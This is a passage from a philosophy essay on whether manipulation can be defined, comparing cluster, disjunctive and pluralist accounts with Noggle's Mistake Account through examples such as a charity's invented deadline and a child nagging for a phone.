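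Cohen distinguishes manipulation from coercion more easily. He notes that coercion suppresses a person's agency, while manipulation stimulates it to work in the way the manipulator wants. A good salesman, for example, gets the customer to want the product. Although a mugger also treats his victim as a thing to control, the machine metaphor fits manipulation better, because a machine is useful to its operator only when it is running.

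### Six out of ten

A rule much simpler than anything Cohen proposes shows how a cluster concept works. Suppose each of the ten criteria is either met or not, and an influence is manipulation if and only if it meets at least six.

No criterion is then necessary, because an influence that fails one can still meet up to nine others. No criterion is sufficient either, and nor are any five together. But the rule is equivalent to a very long disjunctive definition. There are 210 ways of choosing six criteria from ten:

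10! / (6! × 4!) = 210

Ten criteria form 210 different groups of six. An influence meets at least six criteria exactly when it meets all six in at least one of these groups, so we could replace the rule with "criteria 1 to 6, or criteria 1 to 5 and 7, or …", continuing through all 210. Each group is minimal, since removing any criterion leaves only five. Each criterion appears in 126 of the groups.

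Under this rule, cases of manipulation may have surprisingly little in common. Suppose that three influences meet the following criteria, numbered as in Cohen's list above:

| Influence | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

A, B and C are all manipulation. A and B share only the two criteria about intention, which is the minimum overlap for any two qualifying cases, since each must meet at least six of the ten criteria. But no criterion is common to all three, so they are connected only by overlapping similarities, like the fibres in Wittgenstein's thread.

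The threshold determines how much cases of manipulation must have in common. If manipulation required seven of the ten criteria, any three cases would share at least one, because each would lack at most three and together they would lack at most nine. If it required only five, two cases might share none. Noggle's question about why we use one word for both would then be very hard to answer.

An influence also doesn't qualify as manipulation just by resembling another case. Suppose influence D meets only criteria 1 to 5. D shares five criteria with A but isn't manipulation, while B shares only two with A and is.

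A surprise party meets six criteria, so it counts as manipulation under the rule. The guest of honour's friends spend weeks planning it, know which excuse will bring her to the restaurant, and hide what they are doing. They give her a part in a scheme she knows nothing about, she isn't expecting anyone to influence her that evening, and they mean to steer her there, not to inform her. Cohen might accept this result, since he counts many harmless influences as manipulation. Other people will think the result is wrong, because the friends did it for her and she was delighted.

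Weighting the criteria can deal with this. Suppose that a bad effect on the target is worth three points, every other criterion is worth one, and manipulation requires seven. The surprise party gets six points and no longer counts as manipulation. A bad effect is still neither sufficient, at three points, nor necessary, since the other nine criteria could supply seven. The number of minimal sufficient combinations falls from 210 to 162. But if we raised the threshold to ten points, a bad effect would become necessary, because the other criteria add up to only nine. So whether a cluster account has any necessary criteria depends on the weights and the threshold.

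Fixed weights are probably too simple to capture Cohen's view, because he thinks the factors interact. David's hidden hope hardly mattered when Dina had asked for his advice, but it mattered a lot when he approached her. Some criteria also overlap. It is hard to exploit a person's vulnerabilities without getting into her head, so a rule that gives a point for each may count nearly the same thing twice.

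An influence can also meet a criterion to a degree. If we score each of the ten criteria from 0 to 1, an influence that meets all of them to degree 0.6 gets a total of 6, the same as one that meets six fully and the rest not at all. Infinitely many combinations of scores qualify, so nobody could list them all, but we can still state the rule in a sentence, as "a total of at least 6", and the boundary is sharp.

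Cohen's blurred boundary also requires a vague threshold, and a little vagueness can leave many cases undecided. If each of ten criteria is either met or not, there are 1,024 possible combinations. If there is also no fact about whether manipulation requires five, six or seven criteria, the 176 combinations with seven or more clearly count and the 386 with four or fewer clearly don't. The other 462, nearly half, are borderline. Real influences won't be spread evenly over the combinations, so the share of borderline cases in life could be much smaller.

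### Whether a cluster is a disguised disjunction

Philosophers of art have argued about cluster concepts since 2000, when Berys Gaut proposed that art is one. His ten criteria include beauty, expressing emotion, being intellectually challenging, showing an individual point of view, requiring skill, and coming from an intention to make art. He argues that ancient Egyptian art was not intellectually challenging, showed no concern for individuality and did not come from an artistic intention, but that its beauty, skill and complex meaning help make it art. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* is art without being beautiful. *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (Gaut 2005) replies to several critics and maintains that art is a cluster concept and so cannot be defined.

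Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, accept much of this but think that art can be defined. They start from an objection by Aaron Meskin. Gaut had said that all ten of his criteria together are sufficient for being art, that some smaller groups of them are also sufficient, that no criterion is necessary, and that every artwork meets at least one. Meskin adds an eleventh criterion, that the object was made on a Thursday. All four claims are still true of the longer list, so by Gaut's own conditions, being made on a Thursday counts towards being art.

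The remedy is to require that every criterion do some work. Longworth and Scarantino define a minimally sufficient set as a group of properties that is enough for something to be art, but would not be enough with any of them removed. Being made on a Thursday belongs to no such set, because a painting that is art on account of its other properties would still be art if the artist had made it on a Friday. They then define art as a disjunction of minimally sufficient sets. With letters for the properties, the definition has this form:

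art ↔ (P and Q and R) or (Q and R and S and T) or (Q and W) or …

The 210 groups of six are a definition of manipulation in this form. Longworth and Scarantino point out that a disjunction of precise conditions is itself precise, so they add that it may be indeterminate whether some of the sets are sufficient. This lets them keep Gaut's borderline cases as well.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "definition". Gaut reserves it for a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Longworth and Scarantino use it for any statement of the conditions that make something art, whatever its logical form. The six-out-of-ten rule for manipulation is a definition in their sense but not in Gaut's.

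Cohen doubts that any formula, however long, could capture manipulation. If his ten criteria settle every case, he is wrong, at least in principle. If each criterion is simply met or not met, there are only 1,024 combinations, and a list of those that count as manipulation would be a disjunctive definition, however untidy. If the criteria can be met to different degrees, manipulation covers a region of the possible combinations, and that region would exist even if it had no short description. Cohen can avoid this conclusion only if two influences could match on all ten criteria and yet only one of them be manipulation. David's two conversations are not an example of this, because they differ on Cohen's own criteria. In the second, David also exploits Dina's attraction to him, and she has less reason to expect that he is trying to influence her.

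Even so, a cluster account differs from Rudinow's. The grumpy man's lie threatens Rudinow's definition but not a typical cluster account, on which no single feature is enough for manipulation. Rudinow's two alternatives are also informative on their own, but a list of 210 is not, and anyone trying to understand it would look for the short rule that generated it. If we could produce the list only by asking people about each combination, it would record their judgements without explaining them.

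Even if none of ten criteria is necessary, something else might be. Longworth and Scarantino credit this point to Meskin as well, and Gaut himself allows one necessary condition for art, that it be the product of an action. Cohen likewise treats it as more or less uncontroversial that manipulative actions aim to influence someone, which is necessary but far from sufficient. His list could still omit another necessary feature. Noggle proposes a mistake by the target, though Cohen has counterexamples. Maurice Mandelbaum made a similar reply to the Wittgensteinians in 1965, arguing that they had looked for common properties in artworks themselves and neglected the relations between an artwork and its social and historical context. The common feature of manipulation might similarly be a relation between two people, which a list of tactics would not reveal.

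### Cheap resemblance

Something can resemble clear cases of a concept without falling under it. War resembles games but is not a game, and the same problem arises for art. Noël Carroll, whom Longworth and Scarantino quote, imagines an alien carburettor and notes that it resembles Rodin's *The Gates of Hell* at least in being a material object. If resembling a great artwork were enough to make something art, the carburettor would be art. Likewise, if resembling a clear case of manipulation were enough, teaching would be manipulation, because teachers, like Iago, set out to change what people believe, and many plan carefully how to do it.

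The best reply is that a cluster account counts only resemblance in the listed respects, and an influence needs enough of it to be manipulation. Cohen's list for manipulation doesn't include changing someone's beliefs, just as nobody's list for art includes being a material object. A typical teacher is open about what she is doing, acts largely for her students' sake and tries to improve their reasoning, so she meets few of the criteria even if she plans carefully.

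This answers Carroll's objection as long as the list is fixed. Longworth and Scarantino count it as an advantage that their theory easily handles counterexamples to its rivals, since an object that fails one alternative may satisfy another. Gaut is willing to change his list of criteria if a clear counterexample appears. Each position is reasonable by itself, but a theorist who always revises the list and never gives up the form of the theory can fit any data. Cohen has at least committed himself to ten criteria. A case that most people confidently call manipulation but that meets only one or two of them would count against him, and nagging is close to being such a case.

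### Why these criteria?

Even a fixed list needs some explanation of why it includes these criteria. Ackerman includes shrewdness, Cohen doesn't, and it isn't obvious how to decide between them. A theorist who only collects the features people mention when they talk about manipulation describes how they use the word but doesn't explain why they group these features together.

Cohen's best answer to why the criteria belong together is the metaphor of operating a machine, which each criterion helps to make an influence resemble. The metaphor explains getting into the target's head and bypassing rational control well. It explains acting for the influencer's own sake less well, since people often operate machines for someone else's benefit, as bus drivers do. The more of the criteria the metaphor explains, the more it looks like the common feature that a cluster account was supposed to do without.

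A causal explanation is also possible. Murphy's *The Expanded Cluster Account of Art* adapts an idea from Richard Boyd's work on natural kinds, the "homeostatic property cluster", which is a group of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many features partly because they interbreed and live in a common environment, though few or none of these features belong to every member. Something similar might be true of manipulation. People who want to use others for their own ends have a reason to hide it, hidden influence works better on people who aren't expecting any, and someone who knows a person's weaknesses can plan further ahead. This is speculation, but researchers could test it. If the criteria were no more likely to occur together than any ten features chosen at random, the causal explanation would fail. If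 they did tend to occur together, whatever caused this might give manipulation a kind of unity that no definition mentions.

Which features belong on the list for manipulation might depend on what we want the list for. Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, argues that power is a family-resemblance concept, covering domination, empowerment and legitimate authority among other things. He denies that this lets people use the word however they like. They have to justify each use by its usefulness as a conceptual tool, not by an essence. A consumer regulator might then leave out an influencer's intentions, which are hard to prove, and focus on transparency and harm. A couples therapist might care a great deal about intentions and very little about whether anyone else would have expected the behaviour.

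But the regulator and the therapist would then have different concepts of manipulation, and it is unclear why we should combine them. Philosophers of art have faced the same question. Hazelwood (2021), in *Practice-centered pluralism and a disjunctive theory of art*, compares art with the concept of a species, which he thinks has several legitimate and perhaps incompatible criteria, and proposes a disjunctive definition made out of existing theories of art. Magnus and Mag Uidhir, in *Art concept pluralism undermines the definitional project*, agree with him about pluralism and the comparison with species, but think it is a mistake to base a disjunctive definition on them. Manipulation suggests a reason to side with Magnus and Mag Uidhir. If we joined the two concepts with an "or", the regulator would have to investigate salesmen who had the wrong intentions but did nothing hidden or harmful,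 which is what she was trying to avoid when she left intentions out.

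## Judging each tactic without a general definition

A consumer regulator and a couples therapist could also do their jobs without agreeing on what manipulation is. The regulator wants to know whether a company misled its customers, and the therapist whether one partner is wearing the other down. Pluralists would explain and judge each tactic separately. They can point out that once we know what someone did and what was objectionable about it, we may lose little by not calling it manipulation.

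### From the charge to the feature

Anne Barnhill, who defended a definition of manipulation in 2014, argues in *How Philosophy Might Contribute to the Practical Ethics of Online Manipulation* (2022) that people working on practical problems shouldn't spend much time deciding which influences fit the best definition. Her main example is political influence online. Journalists, researchers and campaigners often say that fake accounts or targeted advertisements manipulate voters, but Barnhill finds it unclear what exactly they mean.

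Barnhill doubts that philosophers will ever agree on a definition of manipulation. She thinks that even an agreed definition could do damage if ethicists used it to sort influences and then criticised those that satisfied it for whatever makes manipulation wrong. If manipulation were defined as hidden influence, for example, an advertisement that openly stokes racist fears would not count, and an ethicist who examined only manipulation would stop looking at it. Barnhill calls this "a kind of practical ethics malpractice", because the people who complained that the advertisement was manipulative had noticed something that deserved attention, even though they used the wrong word for it. The ethicist could also examine the influences that failed the definition, but then it isn't clear what she gained by sorting them.

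We may also have to answer the question we wanted a definition to settle before we can apply the definition. In 2012, Barack Obama's campaign kept a database of the issues that mattered most to people who might vote for him, and sent those people information about his positions on those issues. Barnhill asks us to assume that all of it was true. Did the campaign manipulate these voters by telling them only about policies they were likely to care about? On several definitions, the answer depends on how broadly informed a voter ought to be. But if we knew that, we could judge the campaign without the definition.

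Barnhill suggests that we instead find the feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation, and ask whether that feature is objectionable in the circumstances. She suggests asking whether the influence is covert, false or misleading, whether it plays on a weakness, and whether the emotions it causes are appropriate. If it doesn't get people to deliberate, we should also ask whether the situation calls for deliberation. She takes many of these questions from other philosophers' definitions. A definition that covers only some manipulation can still describe one way in which influence goes wrong.

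She also asks what effects an influence has on a large scale. Fake accounts that share a candidate's posts make him look more popular than he is, which may win him real supporters. Public opinion could then shift a lot even if no individual voter suffers much. A definition limited to what one person does to another would not cover this effect.

Even if we agree that an influence is manipulative, it may not be wrong, and even if it is wrong, perhaps nobody should prevent it. For example, a misleading political advertisement may be wrong, but people disagree about whether a social media company should judge which political claims are true.

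### Gibert's appeal to rights

Sophie Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, tries to do without a definition in moral theory as well. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. She rejects the view, which she says most philosophers hold, that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. If the Reductive View is correct, we can ask directly whether someone infringed a right, and it doesn't matter whether he did so by manipulation.

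*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) discusses one of Gibert's examples, in which two friends, Molly and Sue, are both interested in Tom. Molly tells Tom truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled.

Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of our rights against interference and invokes this right because her argument needs it. He also finds it hard to see how a theory could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them. And he doubts that disputes about rights are easier to settle than disputes about definitions. One disputed right is a right against manipulation itself, and whether we have it may depend on whether manipulation has some essential feature that wrongs people. A definition is supposed to identify that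 sort of feature.

This objection is stronger against Gibert's general theory than against her handling of Tom's case. Most people would agree, without needing a theory of rights, that Molly shouldn't have misled Tom. But Gibert's theory implies that every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes some right. It isn't obvious what right a teenager infringes by nagging a parent for a phone, since parents can hardly claim a right to be left alone by their children. Gibert could reply that nagging is usually annoying rather than wrong. That is plausible for the teenager, but less so for a man who nags his wife every evening until she gives up her job.

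### Sunstein's working definition

Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation, so he needs some definition. But he doubts that any single definition will cover everything, and his 2025 book offers two quite different accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the right needs only an approximate definition, one that picks out the kinds of manipulation governments ought to regulate. Sunstein says his definitions are meant to capture a set of important cases, not to be exhaustive.

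His earlier paper *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) contains a definition that could serve this purpose. It counts a statement or action as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. How much is sufficient depends on the situation. As Barnhill explains, shouting "ouch!" at someone who has stepped on your toe makes her feel bad without getting her to reflect, but nobody thinks the situation calls for reflection. Sunstein's hotel with hidden fees is different because people choosing a hotel need to compare full prices.

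A definition for legal use can leave out the nagging teenager, because no government should regulate him. Including things that people should be free to do, such as giving a stirring speech, is a more serious fault. So counterexamples still matter to Sunstein, but only if they show that the definition leaves out behaviour the law should cover or includes behaviour it shouldn't.

### Whether a definition is impossible or unnecessary

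The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Barnhill, Gibert and Sunstein "pragmatic" non-definitionalists, and contrasts them with "principled" ones such as Felicia Ackerman and Cohen, who think a definition is impossible. The pragmatic ones may suspect this too, but they mainly claim that we can answer important questions about manipulation before anyone settles whether it can be defined.

Whether manipulation can be defined is a separate question from whether we need a definition. Biologists might be able to define "mushroom", but someone picking mushrooms for dinner doesn't need that definition as long as they know which ones are poisonous. A judge who has to apply a law that forbids "manipulation" without explaining the word badly needs a definition, even if none is possible.

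If someone found a good definition of manipulation, Ackerman and Cohen would be wrong, but Barnhill could use it as a source of further questions. Gibert's position is less secure, because the definition might show that all manipulation wrongs its target in the same way, and she would then have missed the right that mattered most.

### A charity appeal, feature by feature

Suppose a charity that builds rural clinics emails its supporters about Amina, a four-year-old who died of malaria on the two-day walk to the nearest hospital. The story is true, and the email includes a photograph of her mother. It ends by saying that a rich donor will double any gift made before midnight on Friday. In fact the donor will double gifts whenever they arrive, and the charity invented the deadline because deadlines bring in money. Daniel reads the email on Friday evening, gets upset and gives £100. When he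 later learns that the deadline was false, he complains that the charity manipulated him.

The deadline is a lie, and it affected Daniel's decision. He thought waiting until Saturday would halve the value of his gift, so he didn't compare charities or talk to his wife. £100 is a lot of money to him, and he would normally have thought about it longer. He might have given the same amount in the end, in which case the lie did him little harm, but the charity still deceived him to hurry him. Some people would excuse the lie if it paid for enough malaria treatment. Even they should want to know whether the charity could have raised the money honestly.

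Amina's story is harder to object to. It upset Daniel, but a child's death is upsetting, and a reader who felt nothing would be missing something important about it. The story could still mislead supporters, even if every statement in it were true, if Amina had died of something the clinics can't treat or if the charity spent most of its money on other things. Suppose neither is the case. The story isn't covert either, because people know that charities write to them to ask for money.

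Whether the charity played on a weakness depends on how it chose the recipients. If it wrote to all its supporters, there is little to complain about. But suppose it bought data to identify parents who had recently lost a child, and wrote to them because they would find it hardest to refuse. Sending them the same story would be cruel, though nobody could tell from the email alone.

If many charities invented deadlines, people would learn to ignore them, including real ones after an earthquake. A regulator could also easily forbid false deadlines, since she can ask the charity for its agreement with the donor. A ban on harrowing stories would be a bad idea because it would stop charities from telling people true and important things. So the charity should drop the deadline and keep the story. We can reach this conclusion without settling whether the story itself is manipulative.

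The weakness of this method is that tactics can be objectionable in combination even if each is unobjectionable alone. Suppose the deadline was real, but the charity had known about it for a month and waited until ten o'clock on Friday night to send the email so that nobody would have time to calm down before deciding. Everything in the email is true and the emotion is appropriate, but Daniel still has grounds for complaint. Barnhill's list includes a general question about whether an influence undermines practical reasoning in some other way. An investigator could use it to identify the problem with the late email, but only by considering how the story and the deadline work together. Sunstein's definition has an advantage here because it directs attention to whether the email as a whole gave Daniel a fair chance to reflect.

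### Whether a uniform response means a single wrong

Daniel complained that the charity manipulated him, and people make the same complaint about guilt trips, flattery and gaslighting. Jongepier and Klenk report that Christian Coons and Michael Weber, who edited a 2014 collection of papers on manipulation, wonder whether the concept has any core features that unify all cases. But Coons and Weber also observe that manipulation draws a fairly uniform moral response, which suggests one underlying wrong. Gerald Harrison's review of the collection mentions that they find it natural to describe a manipulator as a "puppeteer", so perhaps the wrong is controlling another person like a puppet.

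Parmer defends a similar idea, that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that an act can be wrong simply because it is manipulation, unless something justifies it or exempts it from the usual rule. He points out that if Gibert is right, the complaint that someone's behaviour is manipulative is never quite valid, and we always have to replace it with a different one. Since people complain of manipulation all the time, Parmer thinks Gibert needs to explain why they are so widely mistaken.

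People may disapprove of everything they call manipulation because they choose the word when they already disapprove. Barnhill suspects that people often call influence manipulative when they find it problematic in some vaguely defined way. A better test would be to describe the tactics without the word and see whether people still react to them all in the same way. They may not, since gaslighting horrifies people and flattery sometimes only amuses them.

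Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is inherently wrong or bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), his side of a debate with Noggle in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, he argues that manipulation is not "pro tanto" wrong. A pro tanto wrong always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. It may be right to break a promise in order to save a life, for example, but breaking the promise still counts against the act. His reason is that some manipulation involves no deception, some involves no exploitation and some shows no disrespect for autonomy, and that any other feature that might make manipulation wrong is also missing from some cases.

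Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that some manipulation is free of wrongs. Every manipulative act might be wrong to some extent, but for different reasons, some because they deceive and others because they exploit. To rule this out, Cohen needs cases of manipulation that aren't wrong in any way.

Cohen's examples of manipulation as a "social lubricant" might provide them. Suppose a host sees a shy guest standing alone. He asks her about a subject he knows she loves, within earshot of someone who shares her interest, and soon she is enjoying the party. He hasn't lied to her or taken advantage of her, and it is hard to see any disrespect. Cohen argues that influences like this help people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse. He thinks they are so much a part of a good human life that it is implausible to regard manipulation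 as bad in itself.

Something can be necessary and still bad in itself. Surgeons have to cut people open, but people would prefer a pill that worked as well. The host's case is different because no other method would have been better. If he had explained to his guest why her shyness was irrational, the evening would have gone worse and she might have felt insulted. This supports Cohen's claim that the host did nothing even slightly bad.

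It is less clear that the host manipulated her. Many people would call him tactful and say that Cohen is using the word "manipulation" too broadly if it covers this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more influences we count as manipulation, the less plausible it is that manipulation is even presumptively wrong. So we can judge the host and the charity without a definition, but we can't say whether manipulation as such is bad without some idea of what it includes.

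### A presumption based on several wrongs

People might be right to be suspicious of manipulation even if its instances don't all share one kind of wrong. Suppose that an ombudsman looks into a hundred complaints of manipulation. In forty cases someone deceived the complainant, in thirty someone exploited a weakness, in twenty someone wore the complainant down, and in the other ten nobody did anything wrong. No one kind of wrong occurs in even half of the cases, but ninety of them involve some wrong. The ombudsman would be sensible to take the next complaint seriously before knowing the details.

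These numbers are invented, but they show how several wrongs can support one presumption. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle asks what makes non-deceptive manipulation wrong if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it is deceptive. A pluralist can answer that it depends on the case. A guilt trip might be wrong because it is cruel, and using a doctor's white coat to influence a patient might be wrong because it abuses the patient's trust. One act can also be wrong in more than one way. In a 2016 paper, Sunstein objects to manipulation both because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity and because it may leave them worse off.

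The ombudsman's presumption is weaker than the one Parmer wants. She uses it to judge what she will probably find, and no longer needs it once she knows all the facts. If Parmer is right, the fact that an act was manipulation still counts against it after that. In Daniel's case, an ombudsman who had already criticised the charity for lying about the deadline to hurry him would have to decide whether manipulating him was a further wrong or whether her criticism already covered it.

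One way to find out is to look at manipulation that seems to involve no other wrong. Parmer recounts several examples from Gibert. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take foolish risks. A shop assistant shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, because he will pay more for a sweater after seeing the price of a suit. Gibert thinks neither the player nor the assistant does anything wrong, though both make someone's reasoning worse.

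Parmer replies that the morality of such tactics is more controversial than Gibert allows. He adds that manipulation could be wrong by default but permissible in competitive activities, whose conventions allow it for the sake of goods that the participants share. This fits basketball, where both players know that taunting is part of the game and can do it to each other. The shop is a harder case because the customer came to buy a sweater, may not know that the order in which he sees prices affects what he will pay, and has no similar trick to use on the assistant. If he would be right to resent what she did, even though she told him no lies and the sweater was worth the money, then manipulation may involve a wrong that Gibert's list of other rights leaves out.

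## The case for a single common feature

Pluralists haven't shown that manipulation lacks a common feature, although their accounts don't need one. Robert Noggle and Michael Klenk both think there is one, and they see an "or" in a definition as a reason to keep looking for it. Noggle looks for it in what happens to the target, while Klenk looks for it in what the manipulator fails to care about.

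### The argument from unity

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle objects that defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" doesn't explain why the two belong together. A doctor who defined a disease as "fever or a rash" might pick out the right patients, but nobody would understand the disease until someone found the virus that caused both symptoms. Noggle admits that manipulation may come in two irreducibly different forms, but he thinks we should accept this only reluctantly, after seriously trying to find something they share.

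In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds that nobody has yet properly explained what pressure is, so a definition of manipulation that mentions it relies on another unexplained concept. He also objects to theorists who meet each counterexample by adding another kind of norm that manipulators violate. He thinks we should prefer a simpler theory if it covers the same cases.

The obvious reply is that one word can cover two kinds of thing. "Jade" is the standard example. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough, often green and good for carving, so carvers and buyers had sensible reasons to use one word. Nobody thinks mineralogists still have to find out what jade is, because the complete answer is that it is either jadeite or nephrite.

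Our use of one word for such different tactics may need explaining, but the explanation could be a fact about us rather than a feature the tactics share. Perhaps we say "manipulation" whenever someone gets their way without argument or force and we dislike how they did it.

A shared feature alone would not refute this. Jadeite and nephrite are both silicates, but so are quartz and most ordinary rocks. A better standard, taken from the publisher's summary of Noggle's book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025), is a feature that all forms of manipulation have and other forms of influence lack. The feature should also explain something, such as why the tactics work or why people resent them.

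Another test is whether findings about one kind of manipulation hold for the other. Jade is two minerals, so a geologist who finds out how jadeite forms still has to find out how nephrite forms. If people who fall for misdirection also tend to give in to nagging, or if the same precautions protect against both, that would be some evidence that manipulation is a single kind. Finding no such connections would suggest that manipulation, like jade, is two kinds with one name.

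### Leading people astray

*Manipulative Actions*, Noggle's first attempt to find a common feature, starts from eight cases. A swindler poses as a policeman to get a woman to withdraw her savings. Iago plants suspicions in Othello's mind, and in a separate case plays on his jealousy. A car advertisement hints that the buyer will be young and desirable. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn the stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Finally, a charity doesn't mention how much of its income it spends on salaries.

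Noggle notices that in many of these cases someone leads the victim astray. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers" that a manipulator can move, and says that each has ideal settings:

- A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to her situation.
- A person's strongest desire should be for what she believes she has most reason to do.
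- An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

For Noggle, to act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from the settings the influencer believes are ideal for that person, or further away than they already are. He wants manipulation to resemble lying, which depends on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar. By the same reasoning, a racist who stirs up fears he thinks are justified isn't a manipulator, though Noggle says what he does may be worse.

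This explains why the same technique can be manipulative on one occasion and innocent on another. Describing starving children in vivid detail is moral persuasion if you want a friend to feel as sad as you think she should, but manipulation if you want to distract her from a decision she needs to make. Noggle concludes that no list of inherently manipulative influences could define manipulation, because what matters is the direction in which the influencer tries to move the other person.

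He also says that readers who don't regard all eight cases as manipulation can treat the word as a technical term for whatever unites them. That is fair, but anyone who does this gives up part of the argument from unity, which started from the fact that we already use one word for all these cases.

### Pressure and akrasia

Noggle's 1996 account treats sulking as a kind of trickery. In one example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese food, so he sulks. Noggle says that Hansel is playing on her sympathy to make his preference seem more important than it is.

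But Gretel might see exactly how little his preference should count, and give in because she can't face an evening with him in that mood. In Klenk's example, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark need not want her to believe anything false, and if he means the threat, she is right to be alarmed. Klenk concludes that manipulation doesn't require trickery.

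Noggle could draw on earlier work for an answer. In 1996 he used akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best, to explain temptation. Satan only has to make Christ want the bread more than he wants to go on fasting, even if Christ still believes he should fast. In 2014 Michael Cholbi suggested that manipulators can wear people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. In his 2020 paper, Noggle argued that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically. Gretel goes to the Chinese restaurant even though she thinks they should go to the Lebanese one. She makes a mistake by acting against her own judgement, although she isn't wrong about any of the facts.

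This gives Noggle his common feature, which is that the person manipulated makes a mistake. People who fall for a trick adopt a faulty state of mind, and people who give in to pressure choose against their own judgement. He defends this Mistake Account in his 2025 book and in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. The wording has changed slightly since 2020, when he defined manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the later theory as treating manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake, which excludes attempts that fail to induce one.

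The Mistake Account also suggests how manipulation differs from coercion. Handing your wallet to a man with a knife isn't a mistake. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held in 1992 that coercion uses incentives so strong that we can't reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. If so, people who give in to coercion usually act sensibly, while people who give in to manipulative pressure do something they themselves think they shouldn't.

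### Three ways to give in to nagging

Suppose Ruth has told her son Ben that he can have a new phone on his birthday but not before. Ben asks for it every day at breakfast, in the car and at bedtime. To Ruth, buying the phone early would be as bad as ten more days of his asking.

She expects Ben to give up within five days, so she thinks she should hold out. But on Tuesday evening she is tired, he starts nagging again, and she orders the phone while thinking that she shouldn't. Ben has told her nothing false, and she has no false beliefs about him or the phone. On the Mistake Account he has still manipulated her, because his nagging got her to act against her own judgement.

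Now suppose Ben is more stubborn and Ruth correctly expects thirty days of nagging. She thinks about it calmly on Sunday morning, decides that this would be worse than an early phone, and orders the phone. She isn't acting akratically, and she isn't obviously making any other mistake. It seems to follow that Ben hasn't manipulated her, although he nagged in the same way and was prepared to keep it up for longer.

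Noggle could say that Ruth must have overlooked something, such as what Ben will learn from winning. In some families that would be true, but she may have thought of it and still decided that peace mattered more. Noggle could also say that Ben's nagging has become a hard bargain or a very mild form of coercion, since giving in to it is now reasonable. This fits Kligman and Culver's distinction, but it has the strange result that nagging becomes less manipulative because the nagger is more determined.

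A third option is to return to the 2020 definition and say that Ben was trying to make his mother crack, even if she did something more sensible. But Ben may have no views about how nagging works. He wants a phone and has noticed that asking again sometimes gets him things. Cohen also doubts that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and cases like Ruth's calm decision make that doubt reasonable.

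In one more version, Ben intends to stop after five days but swears he will go on for thirty. Ruth believes him and orders the phone. This time he has manipulated her by giving her a false belief, so his nagging counts as trickery under the Mistake Account. An observer who only heard Ben asking for the phone couldn't tell which of the three versions had happened.

### Whether all mistakes are alike

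Klenk argues that even the 1996 account is really disjunctive, since it refers to several distinct types of norm. The Mistake Account adds akratic choice to the list. One could therefore suspect that "mistake" is just shorthand for "false belief, misplaced emotion, distorted attention, irrational desire or akratic choice".

Noggle could reasonably answer that manipulation may be unified by its result rather than its mechanism, as sabotage is. Sabotage is deliberately making something fail, and a saboteur can do this by cutting a belt, draining the oil or changing a line of code. These methods have little in common mechanically, but people still regard sabotage as one thing. A common result would also explain why people who find out that someone has manipulated them often feel foolish as well as angry.

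A machine's purpose usually determines what counts as failure, but people's mistakes don't all have the same standard. When Anne bought the broken bike that Bill had described as perfect, she reasoned well from what she believed but was wrong about the facts. When Ruth ordered the phone on Tuesday evening, she went wrong by the standard of her own opinion. If that opinion was too strict, and getting the phone early did Ben only good, then her order was a mistake by her own standard, but judged by the facts it corrected the mistake in her opinion.

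Noggle needs "mistake" to cover both getting the facts wrong and going against one's own judgement, because Ben didn't induce the first kind in this case and Bill didn't induce the second in Anne. That makes his account disjunctive again. He can say that acting against one's own judgement is a failure even when it happens to turn out well, just as a lucky guess is still a guess. That seems right, and it may be all the unity he needs, though it is looser than the single word "mistake" suggests.

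Noggle also thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this doesn't adequately account for the way people experience manipulation as a violation. If Anne had bought a bad bike because she forgot to test the brakes, she would have made a similar mistake and lost the same hundred dollars, but she would have had nobody to resent. A full explanation of her complaint against Bill has to include what he was doing.

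### Self-interest and reasons

On Anne Barnhill's 2014 account, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are likely not to be in the present context. The self-interest condition excludes some kindly influences that Robert Noggle's 1996 account would include. For example, telling a nervous friend that she drives better than she does, to get her through her driving test, gives her a false belief that probably helps her.

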